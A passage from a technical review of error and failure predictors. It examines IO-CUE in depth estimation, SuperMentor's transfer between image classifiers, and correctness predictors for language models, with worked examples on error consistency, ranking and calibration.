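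The alterations are fairly mild. A blur of σ = 1.0 spreads each point over a few pixels in a photograph of 160 by 128 pixels. None of the alterations is nearly as severe as the heaviest noise or fog in the driving tests by Yu and colleagues.

### Pairing a clean photograph with another depth map

In ordinary use, IO-CUE receives an altered photograph together with the base model's depth map for it. A higher forecast could then come from either one. Bramlage and Curio isolated the effect of the depth map with what they call counterfactual inputs. For a network f, a photograph x and an alteration T, the procedure is:

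1. Run the network on the clean photograph to get f(x), and on the altered one to get f(T(x)).
2. Give the predictor the clean photograph with its own depth map, and record the forecast g(x, f(x)).
3. Give the predictor the same clean photograph with the other depth map, and record g(x, f(T(x))).
4. Calculate AUROC for shift, with the forecasts from step 3 as positives and those from step 2 as negatives.

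(The paper doesn't define the negatives explicitly, but this is the natural reading.)

Both groups contain the same clean photographs, so any difference between their forecasts must come from the depth maps. If the predictor ignored the depth maps, the two groups would have identical forecasts and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

Given a clean and a blurred photograph of the same kitchen, a network trained on blur should produce nearly the same depth map for both, so IO-CUE's error forecasts for the two maps should be close. A network trained only on flips might miss the edge of the counter in the blurred version. IO-CUE would then receive the sharp photograph with a poor depth map, and should forecast a larger error.

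### AUROC was lowest on the familiar alteration

For each of the four networks, AUROC was lowest on the alteration that the network had trained with. The effect was strongest for flips and blur. AUROC also tended to rise with the base model's actual error. The sizes of the predicted errors did not carry over to other networks, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many metres of error to expect from a new network.

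Bramlage and Curio show the AUROCs and errors only in a figure. In the text, they give no correlation coefficient and describe the rise as a general trend, without stating how many of the 16 points depart from it.

The four networks had their lowest AUROCs on four different datasets, so the predictor's response must depend on how a particular network handles a particular alteration. If blurred photographs always led to the least suspicious depth maps, for example, every network would have its lowest AUROC on blur, even if one network's AUROCs were higher by a constant amount on every dataset. If each network's lowest score fell on a random dataset, the probability that all four would fall on the dataset matching that network's training would be (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

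We can also draw a conclusion about different networks on the same dataset, which is the better test of whether a predictor responds to a network's errors. Let Aᵢⱼ be the AUROC for network i on alteration j, and number the networks so that network i trained on alteration i. Each Aᵢᵢ is the lowest of that network's four scores, so it is below their average. Averaging over all the networks gives:

¼ Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ < (1/16) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

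The right side also equals the mean AUROC on each dataset, averaged over datasets. So, on average, the AUROC of the network trained on an alteration is lower than the four networks' mean AUROC on it. This doesn't have to hold for every alteration.

Greyscale could be an exception. Bramlage and Curio note that the network trained with colour jitter also has lower error on greyscale photographs, which they attribute to "lateral generalization". Jitter makes colours less reliable during training, so the network probably learns to depend more on shapes and shading. Removing colour altogether is a much larger change than jittering it, but this network already relies less on colour.

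For the colour-jitter network, a failure predictor should therefore have a fairly low AUROC on greyscale photographs, even though the network never trained on them. So plotting AUROC against measured error is more useful than only checking which alteration each network trained on.

### Error or merely change

These results are less conclusive than they look, because a network trained on an alteration such as blur also learns to give similar depth maps for the altered and clean versions of a photograph. When f(T(x)) is close to f(x), the predictor receives almost the same pair of inputs twice. Nearly any predictor would then give similar forecasts, and therefore a low AUROC on the familiar alteration, whether or not it had learned anything about errors.

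The upward trend could have the same cause. Let D be the root-mean-square difference between f(T(x)) and f(x) over all pixels and photographs. For an alteration that leaves the correct depths in place, the triangle inequality gives:

RMSE of f(T(x)) ≤ RMSE of f(x) + D

RMSE is the root-mean-square error against the correct depths. The extra error and the change in the predictor's input can each be large only when D is large. AUROC could therefore rise with error even if the predictor responded only to how far the depth map had moved from its usual values.

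Suppose a wall is 3.0 metres away. One network estimates 2.9 metres from the clean photograph and 2.4 from the blurred one, so its error rises from 0.1 to 0.6 metres. Another estimates 2.4 metres from the clean photograph and 2.9 from the blurred one, so its error falls from 0.6 to 0.1 metres. Both estimates change by 0.5 metres, but a failure predictor should predict a larger error for the blurred photograph only for the first network. Blur usually makes depth estimates worse, so the second case is probably uncommon, and a predictor that only detects changes in the estimate would pass most tests of whether it detects error.

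Other researchers deliberately use change in the output as an uncertainty signal. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) compares a trained network's depth map with a reference map made from an altered version of the image, and derives an uncertainty score for each pixel from the gradients of the difference. Bramlage and Curio's test has both versions of each photograph, so an experimenter could use the distance between f(x) and f(T(x)) as a baseline. If that distance tracked the networks' errors as well as IO-CUE does, the test would give no evidence that learning from errors had helped.

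Stability is only part of the explanation. IO-CUE also seems to have learned that certain changes in a depth map go with larger errors, although it trained on only one map per photograph. If it responded arbitrarily to changed maps, it would lower its forecasts about as often as it raised them, and some AUROCs would fall below 0.5. Bramlage and Curio report informative relative forecasts in all scenarios.

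The original network was trained with a penalty meant to produce clean edges in its depth maps. If its edges were still poor where its errors were large, IO-CUE could have learned, from photographs that were hard for that network, to predict more error around poor edges. Poor edges might well accompany large errors in the four new networks too, since they learned the same task from the same collection.

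### Comparing the map with the photograph

IO-CUE might also forecast more error when the depth map doesn't fit the photograph. That would not necessarily be a flaw. For any depth map m, the expected squared error at a pixel is:

E[(m − y)² | x] = σ²(x) + (m − μ(x))²

This is the same split into noise and squared bias as before, with m in place of the original network's output. Here μ(x) is the average correct depth given the photograph. To predict the error of any network's map, a predictor would in effect need its own estimate of μ(x) to compare with m. IO-CUE could plausibly form one, because it uses the same type of network as the base model.

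Its training doesn't require this, though, because every depth map in the probe set comes from the original network. IO-CUE could learn to treat any departure from that network's map of a photograph as an error. This would work for a new network that is worse than the original, but not for a better one. Suppose the correct depth is 3.0 metres, the original network outputs 2.6 and its replacement outputs 3.0. The predicted error should fall to the noise level, but a predictor that treats departures from 2.6 metres as errors would predict a larger one.

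The cross-network test can't detect this problem. Each AUROC compares one network's maps of altered photographs with the same network's maps of clean ones. If IO-CUE gave high forecasts to everything a new network produced, the forecasts for both groups would rise together, and the AUROC might hardly change.

*Rigorous Frequentist Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) also gives a model both an input and an earlier output. It trains the model to make a second prediction given its first, then measures uncertainty from how the second prediction responds to the first. That model learns during training how to use the extra input, whereas IO-CUE's response to an unexpected depth map is a by-product of training on expected ones.

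### Flipped depth maps

Flipping needs separate treatment because it also reverses the correct depth map. Even if the network predicts the flipped photograph's depth perfectly, its map will be badly wrong when paired with the original photograph. The experimenter can avoid this by flipping the map back before giving it to the predictor.

The paper doesn't say whether Bramlage and Curio did so. The public code, biggzlar's *Input-Output-Conditioned Uncertainty Estimation (IO-CUE)*, includes all the experiments in the submission, so its scripts should show whether they did.

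If the researchers had left the maps reversed and IO-CUE compared each one closely with the photograph, the network trained on flips should have had a high AUROC on flips, because its accurate but reversed maps would look wrong beside the original photographs. Instead, this was the network's lowest score. So either the researchers flipped the maps back, or IO-CUE's forecasts depend little on whether the left side of the map matches the left side of the photograph. In the second case, IO-CUE would mostly be using the general look of the map, such as the quality of its edges.

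Bramlage and Curio's noise experiment also suggests that IO-CUE does not react strongly to every mismatch between a photograph and a depth map. Its forecasts for noisy photographs were slightly lower with the depth maps of their clean versions than with their own. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only the original network, and noise doesn't move objects as a flip does.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

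A predictor that receives only the depth map would be a useful control, because it can't compare the map with the photograph. BayesCap is one such predictor. Bramlage and Curio trained it for their other depth experiments but don't report its results for this one. If it showed the same pattern across the 16 combinations, signs of error in the depth map alone would be enough to produce that pattern. A failure might be due to BayesCap's different loss, so a version of IO-CUE trained without the photograph would be a better control.

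To measure the effect of a mismatch directly, researchers could test all four pairings of a clean or altered photograph with a clean or altered photograph's depth map. For alterations that leave the correct depths in place, the mismatch effect is:

[g(x, f(T(x))) + g(T(x), f(x))] − [g(x, f(x)) + g(T(x), f(T(x)))]

The first bracket contains the mismatched pairs and the second the matched ones. A perfect error forecast gives zero, because both brackets contain the same two depth maps with the same errors.

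Suppose the forecasts of squared error are:

| | Depth map from clean photograph | Depth map from blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The forecasts for the mismatched pairs and the matched pairs both sum to 0.16, so the mismatch adds nothing, although the photograph and the depth map each raise the forecast. If the forecast in the bottom right were 0.08, the matched pairs would sum to 0.12, leaving a mismatch effect of 0.04. Bramlage and Curio's experiments don't cover all four pairings for any alteration. The noise experiment doesn't pair the clean photograph with the noisy photograph's depth map, and the cross-network experiment uses only clean photographs.

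Even if the mismatch effect were zero, the predictor might be responding to any unusual depth map, accurate or not, rather than to error. To test this, researchers could group photographs by how much the network's depth map changed, then check whether forecasts rise with error within each group. This needs no further training because they already have the correct depths. A simpler test would be to replace the original network with a more accurate one and see whether the forecasts on clean photographs fall.

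The experiment also needs several networks retrained without any alteration, each from different random starting weights. Their depth maps would still differ slightly, so testing them would show how much IO-CUE's AUROC varies for reasons unrelated to the alterations. Without that baseline, it's hard to judge whether a small difference in AUROC between two of the four networks comes from the alterations.

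### From this test to ordinary use

A deployed failure predictor would receive the altered photograph along with the depth map made from it. Bramlage and Curio don't report results for that pairing on the four new networks. Their counterfactual test supplies the clean photograph instead, which is easier in one way because the predictor can check the depth map against a sharp, familiar image. If the photograph is blurred, the edge of the kitchen counter may be missing from both, leaving less evidence of a mistake.

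An altered photograph's appearance alone could also raise the forecasts, as noise did, even for a network trained to handle the alteration. The forecasts could therefore differ less between networks in ordinary use than in the counterfactual test. IO-CUE might rank each network's altered photographs above its clean ones without showing which network handles them well.

In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) argue more broadly that existing methods for adding uncertainty estimates to a finished model either inherit its misplaced confidence or only reshape its predictions, with nothing to teach them when to be uncertain. Their method attaches a second model to the frozen one and explicitly teaches it when to be uncertain.

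Their criticism wasn't aimed at IO-CUE, which trains on actual errors and can learn that some of the original network's confident-looking depth maps are wrong. But the criticism applies more strongly after the base model changes. If a new network makes mistakes that leave its depth maps looking normal, IO-CUE has no examples of them to learn from.

The cross-network test also covers only networks whose training differed in narrow ways. All four were trained on NYU photographs, as were the original network and IO-CUE. The networks probably make many of the same mistakes, such as those caused by mirrors, and produce similar depth maps when they do. A network trained on another collection of rooms might make different mistakes. Bramlage and Curio report no change of architecture, so the test provides no evidence about networks that compute depth maps differently.

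No independent group appears to have published a replication. Reutlingen University's *Publikationen* (2026) lists a later version, retitled *IO-CUE: Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification as Behavioral Probing for Robust Dense Regression*, as accepted at the 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. The entry still links to the June 2025 preprint.

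## Does a failure predictor still work when the network's architecture changes?

Bramlage and Curio's depth networks all had the same architecture. Han and Zhang tested transfer between a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using failure predictors that take only the image as input.

### Training and scoring the predictors

Each failure predictor is a large image network with one of the same two architectures, and it starts from weights trained to classify ImageNet. It has two outputs. One is the estimated probability that the base model is right, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss L_r on right-or-wrong labels. The other is a full set of class probabilities r(k), which training pulls towards the base model's probabilities b(k):

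L_d = Σₖ b(k) ln[b(k)/r(k)]

This loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In epoch n of N, the total loss is:

L = αL_r + (1 − α)L_d, where α = (n/N)^q

Training therefore starts mostly with imitation and ends with error prediction alone. The exponent q controls how quickly the weight shifts. Halfway through, imitation has half the weight if q = 1, 87.5% if q = 3 and only 7% if q = 0.1. Han and Zhang used all of these values, depending on the dataset and the predictor's architecture. Removing imitation lowered the accuracy of ResNet50 predictors of the transformer's errors from 64.9% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.1% to 61.8% on ImageNet.

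The experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each dataset, Han and Zhang took images that the base models had not trained on and made nine versions of the collection:

- the clean images
- four mild corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter and stronger or weaker colours)
- four adversarial attacks, called PGD, CW, Jitter and PIFGSM

The training set contains 70% of the original images and the test set contains the other 30%. Every altered version of an image is in the same set as its original, so a predictor can't score well by memorizing training photographs. The score is balanced accuracy averaged over the test sets from all nine versions, and chance is 50%.

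### Swapping the base model

Han and Zhang trained each failure predictor on one of the nine versions. With three datasets, two base models, two predictor architectures and three runs of each combination, they had 324 predictors. They then tested each predictor on the base model it had not been trained on. When they plotted accuracy on the original base model against accuracy on the other, most points lay near the diagonal, so most predictors lost little accuracy.

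Accuracy wasn't high to begin with, though. The best predictor, SuperMentor, is a transformer trained only on images altered by the PIFGSM attack. It averaged 70.4% for the ResNet50 on ImageNet. The best baseline, a predictor trained on errors on clean images with a different loss ("steep slope"), averaged 66.7%, and MSP with a threshold of 0.7 averaged 65.1%.

These averages match a mean over 25 test sets, in which the clean images count once and each of the eight alterations counts at three strengths. Attacks therefore have 48% of the weight and clean images 4%. Separating the groups changes the picture:

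| Method | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperMentor | 73.3% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| Steep slope loss | 68.6% | 68.4% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| MSP, threshold 0.7 | 77.5% | 73.2% | 56.1% | 65.1% |

MSP is about four points better than SuperMentor on both clean and corrupted images. SuperMentor is better overall because MSP is close to chance on three of the four attacks, which often produce confident mistakes. For blur or noise, a developer who installs a new classifier would probably do better with that classifier's MSP than with a failure predictor transferred from the old one. The transferred predictor is more useful against attacks, or when the new classifier's probabilities are unavailable.

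SuperMentor also did worse on some natural shifts it had not been trained on. It scored about 70% on photographs with swapped backgrounds, but only 62% on artistic renditions and 63% on sketches.

### Why slightly damaged images make better training data

On all three datasets, predictors trained on attacked images did better on average than those trained on clean or corrupted ones, but the attacks have to be weak. On CIFAR-10, a predictor trained on PIFGSM images scored 74.3% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, and 49.7%, about chance, when the limit was 8/255. Stronger speckle noise also made worse training data, although the two mildest levels gave similar results.

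Han and Zhang explain this in terms of the base model's decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another. A weak attack moves an image just across the boundary, so a predictor trained on such images learns where the boundary is. Heavily altered images, by contrast, lie far from it.

The number of mistakes may matter too. The ResNet50 is right on 97% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so it misclassifies only about 210 of the 7,000 clean training images. An attack creates many more errors, though a very strong one could leave too few correct answers to learn from. A shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation, because the clean ImageNet training images include over 8,000 errors and attacked images still gave better predictors.

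The comparison also favours predictors trained on attacked images because four of the nine test versions are attacks. A predictor trained on one attack is tested on that attack and three similar ones, while a predictor trained on clean images has only one test set like its training data. Even training on all nine versions of CIFAR-10 raised the average only from 74.3% to 78.4%. The image alone may not contain enough information for a predictor to do much better, at least at this size.

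The predictor's own architecture made a larger difference. In predicting the ResNet50's errors on CIFAR-10, transformers trained on attacked images scored 73.1% and ResNet50s scored 61.9%, so matching the predictor's architecture to the base model's gave no advantage.

### Shared difficulty and a network's own mistakes

Transfer is possible because some images are difficult for nearly every network. Let e_f(x) be 1 if network f is wrong on image x and 0 if it is right. Let h(x) be the share of networks that are wrong on x, counting all the networks a developer might plausibly train for the task. We can then write:

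e_f(x) = h(x) + s_f(x)

Here h(x) is the image's shared difficulty, and s_f(x) is whatever is peculiar to network f. Over all the networks, s_f(x) averages zero for each image. A predictor r(x) that sees only the image gives the same forecast for every network. If we draw a new network at random, its mean squared error is:

E[(r(x) − e_f(x))²] = E[(r(x) − h(x))²] + E[h(x)(1 − h(x))]

The predictor can reduce only the first term, and its best possible forecast is h(x). The second term is largest for images that about half the networks get wrong.

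Suppose instead that a predictor reproduces the errors of network A perfectly, so r(x) = e_A(x). If network B is an independent draw, the predictor's mean squared error on B is 2E[h(x)(1 − h(x))], twice that of a predictor that outputs only the shared difficulty h(x). The error doubles because A's idiosyncratic errors add noise to predictions for B.

A small example shows what this means for balanced accuracy. Networks A and B are each wrong on 20 of 100 images:

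| Outcome | Images | Flagged by a perfect predictor of A | Flagged by a predictor of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Only A wrong | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Only B wrong | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Both right | 72 | 0 | 14 |

The perfect predictor of A's errors has a balanced accuracy of 100% on A. On B it catches 12 of 20 errors and accepts 72 of 80 right answers, so its balanced accuracy falls to 75%. The predictor of difficulty catches 14 of 20 errors and accepts 62 of 80 right answers on each network. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 74% on both, which is no better on B than the predictor of A's errors.

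A small drop in accuracy after a swap is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is good. The predictor may never have learned much about the original network. Han and Zhang's accuracies were around 70%, so this could explain much of their result.

The split also applies to depth estimation, where the expected squared error is noise plus squared bias. The noise is the same for every network, so a forecast of it transfers completely. A forecast of the squared bias averaged over networks also transfers, but a forecast of one network's departure from that average doesn't.

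### How much do networks' errors overlap?

Researchers measure overlap with *error consistency*, which corrects for the agreement that two networks would have by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Networks A and B in the example are both right or both wrong on 84% of the images. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. When two networks have the same error rate, a predictor that perfectly identifies one network's errors has a balanced accuracy of ½ + κ/2 on the other's, which here is the 75% found above.

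Han and Zhang report enough counts to calculate the error consistency (κ) of their own networks, which is 0.62. On the 15,000 clean ImageNet test images, both networks were wrong on 2,225, only the ResNet50 on 1,352 and only the transformer on 561. If the errors were independent, both networks would have been wrong on about 660. A perfect predictor of the ResNet50's errors would score 84% when used to predict the transformer's errors.

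They also report how often SuperMentor, trained on the ResNet50's errors, was correct on each of these groups. The figures are 78.7% when both networks were wrong, 78.0% when only the ResNet50 was and 76.5% when only the transformer was. The paper doesn't say whose answers define "correct" for each group, but the most plausible reading is that these are the shares of images that SuperMentor flagged. (If it had to forecast the transformer's result in every group, the figures would imply that it predicted the transformer about 11 points better than the network it trained on.)

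On this reading, SuperMentor flags images that only the ResNet50 gets wrong about as often as images that only the transformer gets wrong. It has learned which images are hard but almost nothing about which network will fail on them. The counts, combined with its 73.3% balanced accuracy on the ResNet50, imply about 72% on the transformer.

The overlap isn't limited to these two networks. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of one ImageNet network, each with a single change, such as a different architecture, optimiser or set of random starting weights. Error consistency with the original was about 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture reduced the overlap no more than leaving some randomness in the hardware's arithmetic did. A predictor that sees only the image may therefore work as well on a new architecture as on a retrained copy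 of the old one.

They then compared eleven very different networks, including a transformer, a recurrent network and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. They call an image "trivial" if at most one network gets it wrong, and "impossible" if at most one gets it right. On ImageNet, 46.0% of images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. When the researchers removed both groups, error consistency fell sharply and was near zero for many pairs of networks.

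Some of that fall in κ comes from the procedure. With two networks, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with eleven networks, but it still lowers κ. The result still fits the split above, since the remaining images have intermediate h(x), where predicted difficulty is a poor guide to whether a particular network will fail.

An image's difficulty is also partly visible in the image itself. Meding and colleagues asked people which of two images, one trivial and one impossible, was easier for a network, and they chose correctly 81% of the time. A failure predictor could use the same visual clues without any information about the base model.

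Wrong labels inflate the overlap, because every network that recognises a mislabelled object counts as wrong. About 6% of these ImageNet images have label errors, but Meding and colleagues found that these errors account for only a small part of the impossible group. The overlap persists on shifted images. Meding and colleagues cite 2020 measurements by Geirhos and colleagues, who found κ values of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 between convolutional networks on three shifted datasets. If two networks have equal error rates, a perfect predictor of one network's errors would score 81%, 74% and 84% on the other.

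### New language models on familiar tasks

Developers often replace the language models they use, so a failure predictor that needs thousands of graded answers from each new model takes a lot of work to maintain. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid retraining the predictor by giving it information about the new model.

One is to give the new model a short test. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trained a single predictor on the graded answers of many models. Its inputs describe both the question and the model:

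1. Choose 100 reference questions from the training data.
2. Record which of them each model answers correctly. This list of 100 results describes the model.
3. Describe a new question by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, or by the embedding's similarity to those of the reference questions.
4. Train the predictor to forecast success from the two descriptions together.

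For a new model, only step 2 has to be repeated. If the model failed the reference questions about causes and effects, the predictor can predict that it will fail a similar question.

The researchers made the test hard by using test models unlike those in training. For one collection, which had 37,529 reasoning questions, they trained on older OpenAI models and tested on four versions of GPT-4. For the other, they tested on models from Anthropic and Meta after training on models from other companies. On new questions from familiar tasks, the general predictor was only slightly worse than predictors trained separately for each test model. On the reasoning collection, each of those separate predictors needed over 26,000 graded answers from its model. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

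One baseline pooled the training models' results and ignored the new model's hundred test answers, so it could learn only which questions are hard for models in general. On familiar tasks, the general predictor almost always matched or beat this baseline, so the hundred answers contain some useful information about how a new model differs from the others.

The other approach is to show the predictor the new model's answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on graded answers from eight models. It receives the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it, and outputs the probability that the response is correct. They tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with two models that were not in the training data. The table gives AUROC for failure:

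| Failure predictor | Phi-3-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The model judging its own answers, untrained | 0.643 | 0.861 |
| Trained on this model's answers | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Trained on eight other models' answers | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general predictor matched or beat the one trained specifically for each model. But it had about eight times as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show that other models' errors are better training data than a model's own. Phi-3-mini is a stronger test than the larger Qwen3 model because the training data included a smaller Qwen3 model but no Phi models.

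The limit derived above doesn't apply to a predictor that sees the model's answer. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a predictor that has learned the correct capital can flag the mistake even if no other model makes it. This task is closer to grading answers than to forecasting errors, so what the predictor has learned about the subject also matters. Qwen2.5-72B, which is more accurate on MMLU than Llama3-70B, was also better at judging both models' answers after fine-tuning.

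Xiao and colleagues also trained predictors that were given only the question. Llama3-70B predicted its own success no better than Qwen2.5-72B predicted it (77.6% versus 78.2% accuracy), so it had no useful information about its weaknesses that Qwen2.5-72B lacked. Training on data from eight models instead of one raised accuracy by two percentage points, which suggests that language models, like image classifiers, fail on some of the same inputs. When the predictor was also given the model's choice among the four options, accuracy rose by seven points for the predictor trained on eight models and by four for the one trained on a single model.

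Giving the predictor the model's name mattered less. A pooled predictor that saw the question and the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.852 with the name and 0.847 without it. A predictor trained on a single model had an AUROC of 0.810. Most of what the pooled predictor learned therefore applies across models, at least on exam questions that it can often answer correctly itself.

### Familiar language models on new tasks

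Predicting failure is harder on new tasks than on new models. When Pacchiardi and colleagues also held out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic or legal reasoning, performance generally dropped and no method was consistently best. On several of these splits, the general predictor did worse than simpler baselines, sometimes including the one that ignored the new model. Even predictors trained on thousands of the test model's own answers did poorly on some splits, so the main problem was the unfamiliar questions.

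Part of this may be due to how a predictor describes a question. An embedding represents what a question is about, and arithmetic questions resemble few others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes questions by what they require. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts success from these 19 numbers.

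They applied this to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and compared it with two predictors that use the text directly. The figures are AUROC averaged over 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Test questions | 19 ratings | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
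| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings have no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they do better on new ones. The predictor that uses embeddings does slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, possibly because it has learned which familiar benchmarks are hard and gets the others wrong.

Part of the ratings' success comes from the form of the questions, such as whether they are multiple choice. With only three numbers, for how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess, the random forest still reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks it reached only 0.644 with those numbers, so the ratings of knowledge and reasoning matter more there.

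Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate predictor to each model, so these results do not show transfer between models. They also trained one predictor on all 15 models together, with similar results, but held none of the models out. A simpler version of their method could suit new models because it needs no trained predictor. It estimates a model's ability aᵢ on each scale i and compares it with the question's demand dᵢ using 1/(1 + e^(dᵢ − aᵢ)), which is close to 1 when ability far exceeds demand. The forecast is a generalised average of these values and the guessing score. Its AUROC was 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the random forest. Estimating the abilities still requires graded answers from the new model.

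Xiao and colleagues found better transfer to new tasks, again with a predictor that sees the answer. A predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA's factual questions about as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 versus 0.895), but its probabilities were less accurate. Both datasets mostly test factual knowledge, so a predictor that can check facts has an advantage on both.

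Predictors that use a language model's internal values are much less reliable on new tasks. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests this with probes, simple classifiers trained on those values to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Probes trained on one set of questions about common misconceptions had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. New probes trained on each of those datasets worked well, so the information was present, but in a different direction in the model's internal space. Training on several datasets together raised the transfer scores of one 7-billion-parameter model by about 30 points.

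How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. On a new dataset, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of this margin, while the average margin became negative for a Gemma and a Qwen model. The Gemma probe was more accurate than the Qwen probe on its own datasets but lost more after transfer, so accuracy on familiar questions didn't indicate which probe would transfer.

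## When can predicted errors be trusted as a ranking, and when as amounts?

IO-CUE ranked inputs usefully on retrained networks even though the amounts it predicted were wrong. This can happen because a ranking demands less of a failure predictor. Let e(x) be the base model's expected error on input x, and suppose the forecast is some function h of that error:

g(x) = h(e(x))

If h always increases, the forecasts rank the inputs correctly, even if h halves or squares every error. To read a forecast as an amount, we need h(e) = e, so that a forecast of 0.3 metres means an average error of 0.3 metres.

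It isn't always obvious whether a system needs predicted errors to give the right ranking or the right amounts. Sending the tenth of each day's photographs with the highest predicted errors to a person requires only the ranking. The similar rule of rejecting every photograph with a predicted error above 0.5 metres requires the amounts. If predictions fall to half the true error on new data, this rule accepts errors of up to 1 metre. Estimating the average error in a new building is less demanding, because the predictions only need to be right on average.

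### When the scale differs between groups

The order can also fail if h is different for different groups of inputs. Suppose a failure predictor is exact on clean photographs but forecasts only half the true error on shifted ones:

| Photograph | Actual error (metres) | Forecast (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shifted A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Shifted B | 1.0 | 0.5 |

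Within each group, the predicted errors rank the photographs correctly. In the combined list, clean B ranks above shifted A, which has the larger error. Someone with time to check two of the four photographs would pick shifted B and clean B, and miss shifted A's error of 0.6 metres.

More generally, suppose forecasts on shifted data are a fraction c of the true error. A shifted input with error s then ranks below every clean input whose error lies between cs and s. If c = 0.5 and s = 0.6 metres, it ranks below every clean input with an error between 0.3 and 0.6 metres.

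Forecasts that are too high on shifted data cause the opposite problem by moving harmless shifted inputs to the top of the list. IO-CUE's forecasts rose this way when Bramlage and Curio added noise to a photograph but kept the depth map from the clean version.

Rank correlation can therefore be high within each group but low on the combined data, or the reverse, so researchers need to report both.

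### Better amounts with a worse ranking

Predicted errors can improve as amounts but get worse as a ranking. Bramlage and Curio trained IO-CUE predictors on 10%, 50% and 100% of the NYU training photographs, flipping half of them at random, for 10,000 steps each. With more photographs, the likelihood and calibration improved, but the rank correlation between forecast and actual error fell (the values are given only in a plot). They interpret this to mean that a predictor trained on a small probe set can detect when the base model is wrong, but not necessarily by how much.

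This result is possible because IO-CUE's loss doesn't measure whether forecasts are in the right order. Suppose the squared errors on two inputs are 0.04 and 0.36. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.09 have the right order but are a quarter of the right size, and their average loss is 0.25. A forecast of 0.20 for both inputs doesn't rank them, but it has a lower, and so better, average loss of −0.30.

Probe-set size is a less certain explanation. Bramlage and Curio trained every predictor for the same number of steps so that only the variety of the data would differ, but this also changed how often each photograph was repeated. With 32 photographs per step, the predictor with the smallest probe set trained on each one more than 100 times, and the one with the full set about 12 times. The first may have overfitted, which would lower its likelihood on new photographs, and the second may have needed more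 training to rank errors well.

Predicted amounts can be accurate even with a small probe set. In the main experiment, IO-CUE also trained on 10% of the data, but for 30,000 steps and without flips, and its amounts were accurate on ordinary photographs. So "when but not by how much" describes one training setup, not failure predictors in general.

### Which error should the predictor learn?

In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) tested whether a developer who cares about squared error does best by training the failure predictor on squared error. ("Assessor" is their word for a failure predictor that doesn't see the base model's output.) They used ten tabular regression datasets. For each one, they trained 255 base models, all built from decision trees, and then trained a single assessor to predict the errors of all 255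 from the input and a description of the model, such as its type and settings.

They compared absolute error, squared error and a "logistic" error that levels off for large mistakes. If r is the difference between prediction and correct answer, the logistic error is:

L(r) = 2/(1 + e^(−B|r|)) − 1, where B = ln 3/(average |r|)

This measure is 0 for a perfect prediction, 0.5 for an error of average size, and close to 1 for a very large one. An assessor trained on it predicts values that the developer can convert back into absolute or squared errors.

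Assessors trained on logistic error often gave the best ranking. When the assessors used XGBoost, a common tree-based method, those trained on logistic error beat those trained directly on squared error by a net score of 8 over ten datasets, with a win scored as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Their net score against assessors trained on absolute error was 3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that squared error gives too much weight to extreme cases, many of which are outliers that no assessor could predict. This explanation would also fit the driving tests by Yu, Franchi and colleagues, where the Laplace loss, which is less sensitive to huge errors, held up best under heavy corruption.

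In all ten datasets, assessors trained on signed errors, which also record whether the base model was too high or too low, ranked absolute errors less accurately than assessors trained on absolute errors. If errors of +0.5 and −0.5 are equally likely, the average signed error is 0, so an assessor that learns this average predicts no error.

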